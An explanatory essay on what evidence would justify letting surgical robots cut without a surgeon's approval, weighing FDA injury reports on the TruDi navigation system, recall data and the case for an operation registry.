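Surgical organisations have said little about cuts that a robot makes without a surgeon's approval. SAGES has focused on gaps in regulation, and Chirurgie 4.0 insists on the surgeon's final authority. Neither seems to have stated what evidence would justify allowing such cuts.

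### What reports of injuries can show

Once a device is on sale, the FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined reports on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the three or so years before the makers added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received eight reports, one of them about an injury. In the roughly four years afterwards, it received at least 100, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

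That is an increase from fewer than three reports a year to about 25. But Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, and if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. People may also report more once a device is in the news. The company that now owns TruDi says that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that it caused an injury. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

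The FDA warns that adverse event reports may be duplicated, incomplete or wrong, and that it can be difficult to confirm from a report whether the device caused the event. Injuries can also go unreported. A patient whose bile duct narrows two years after the operation may see a different doctor, who has no reason to suspect the robot.

Incident reports are much better at showing how things go wrong than how often. Alemzadeh and colleagues used almost 1,500 of them to define the accidents and hazards for their STPA. In a larger set of over 10,000 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, 88% involved device or instrument malfunctions. There were also 536 system errors during operations, and in 488 of these the team had to restart the robot, switch to another method or postpone the operation. A company planning rescue drills could learn a lot from such cases. But the reports would probably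 miss the typical bile duct injury, because a robot that cuts the wrong duct without malfunctioning produces no error message.

Recalls are another warning sign. Reuters cites a study that linked 60 AI devices authorised by the FDA to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The agency also has fewer staff to investigate problems. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its key units left or lost their jobs in early 2025, although the government says it is still recruiting.

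To measure an injury rate, the FDA or the manufacturer would need a registry of every operation with the robot, including the ones that went well. Each entry should record the software version, which duct the robot chose, any approval or veto by a surgeon, and the patient's condition years later. The FDA already encourages registries for surgical robots, and it could make one a condition of sale for a robot that cuts without a surgeon's approval.
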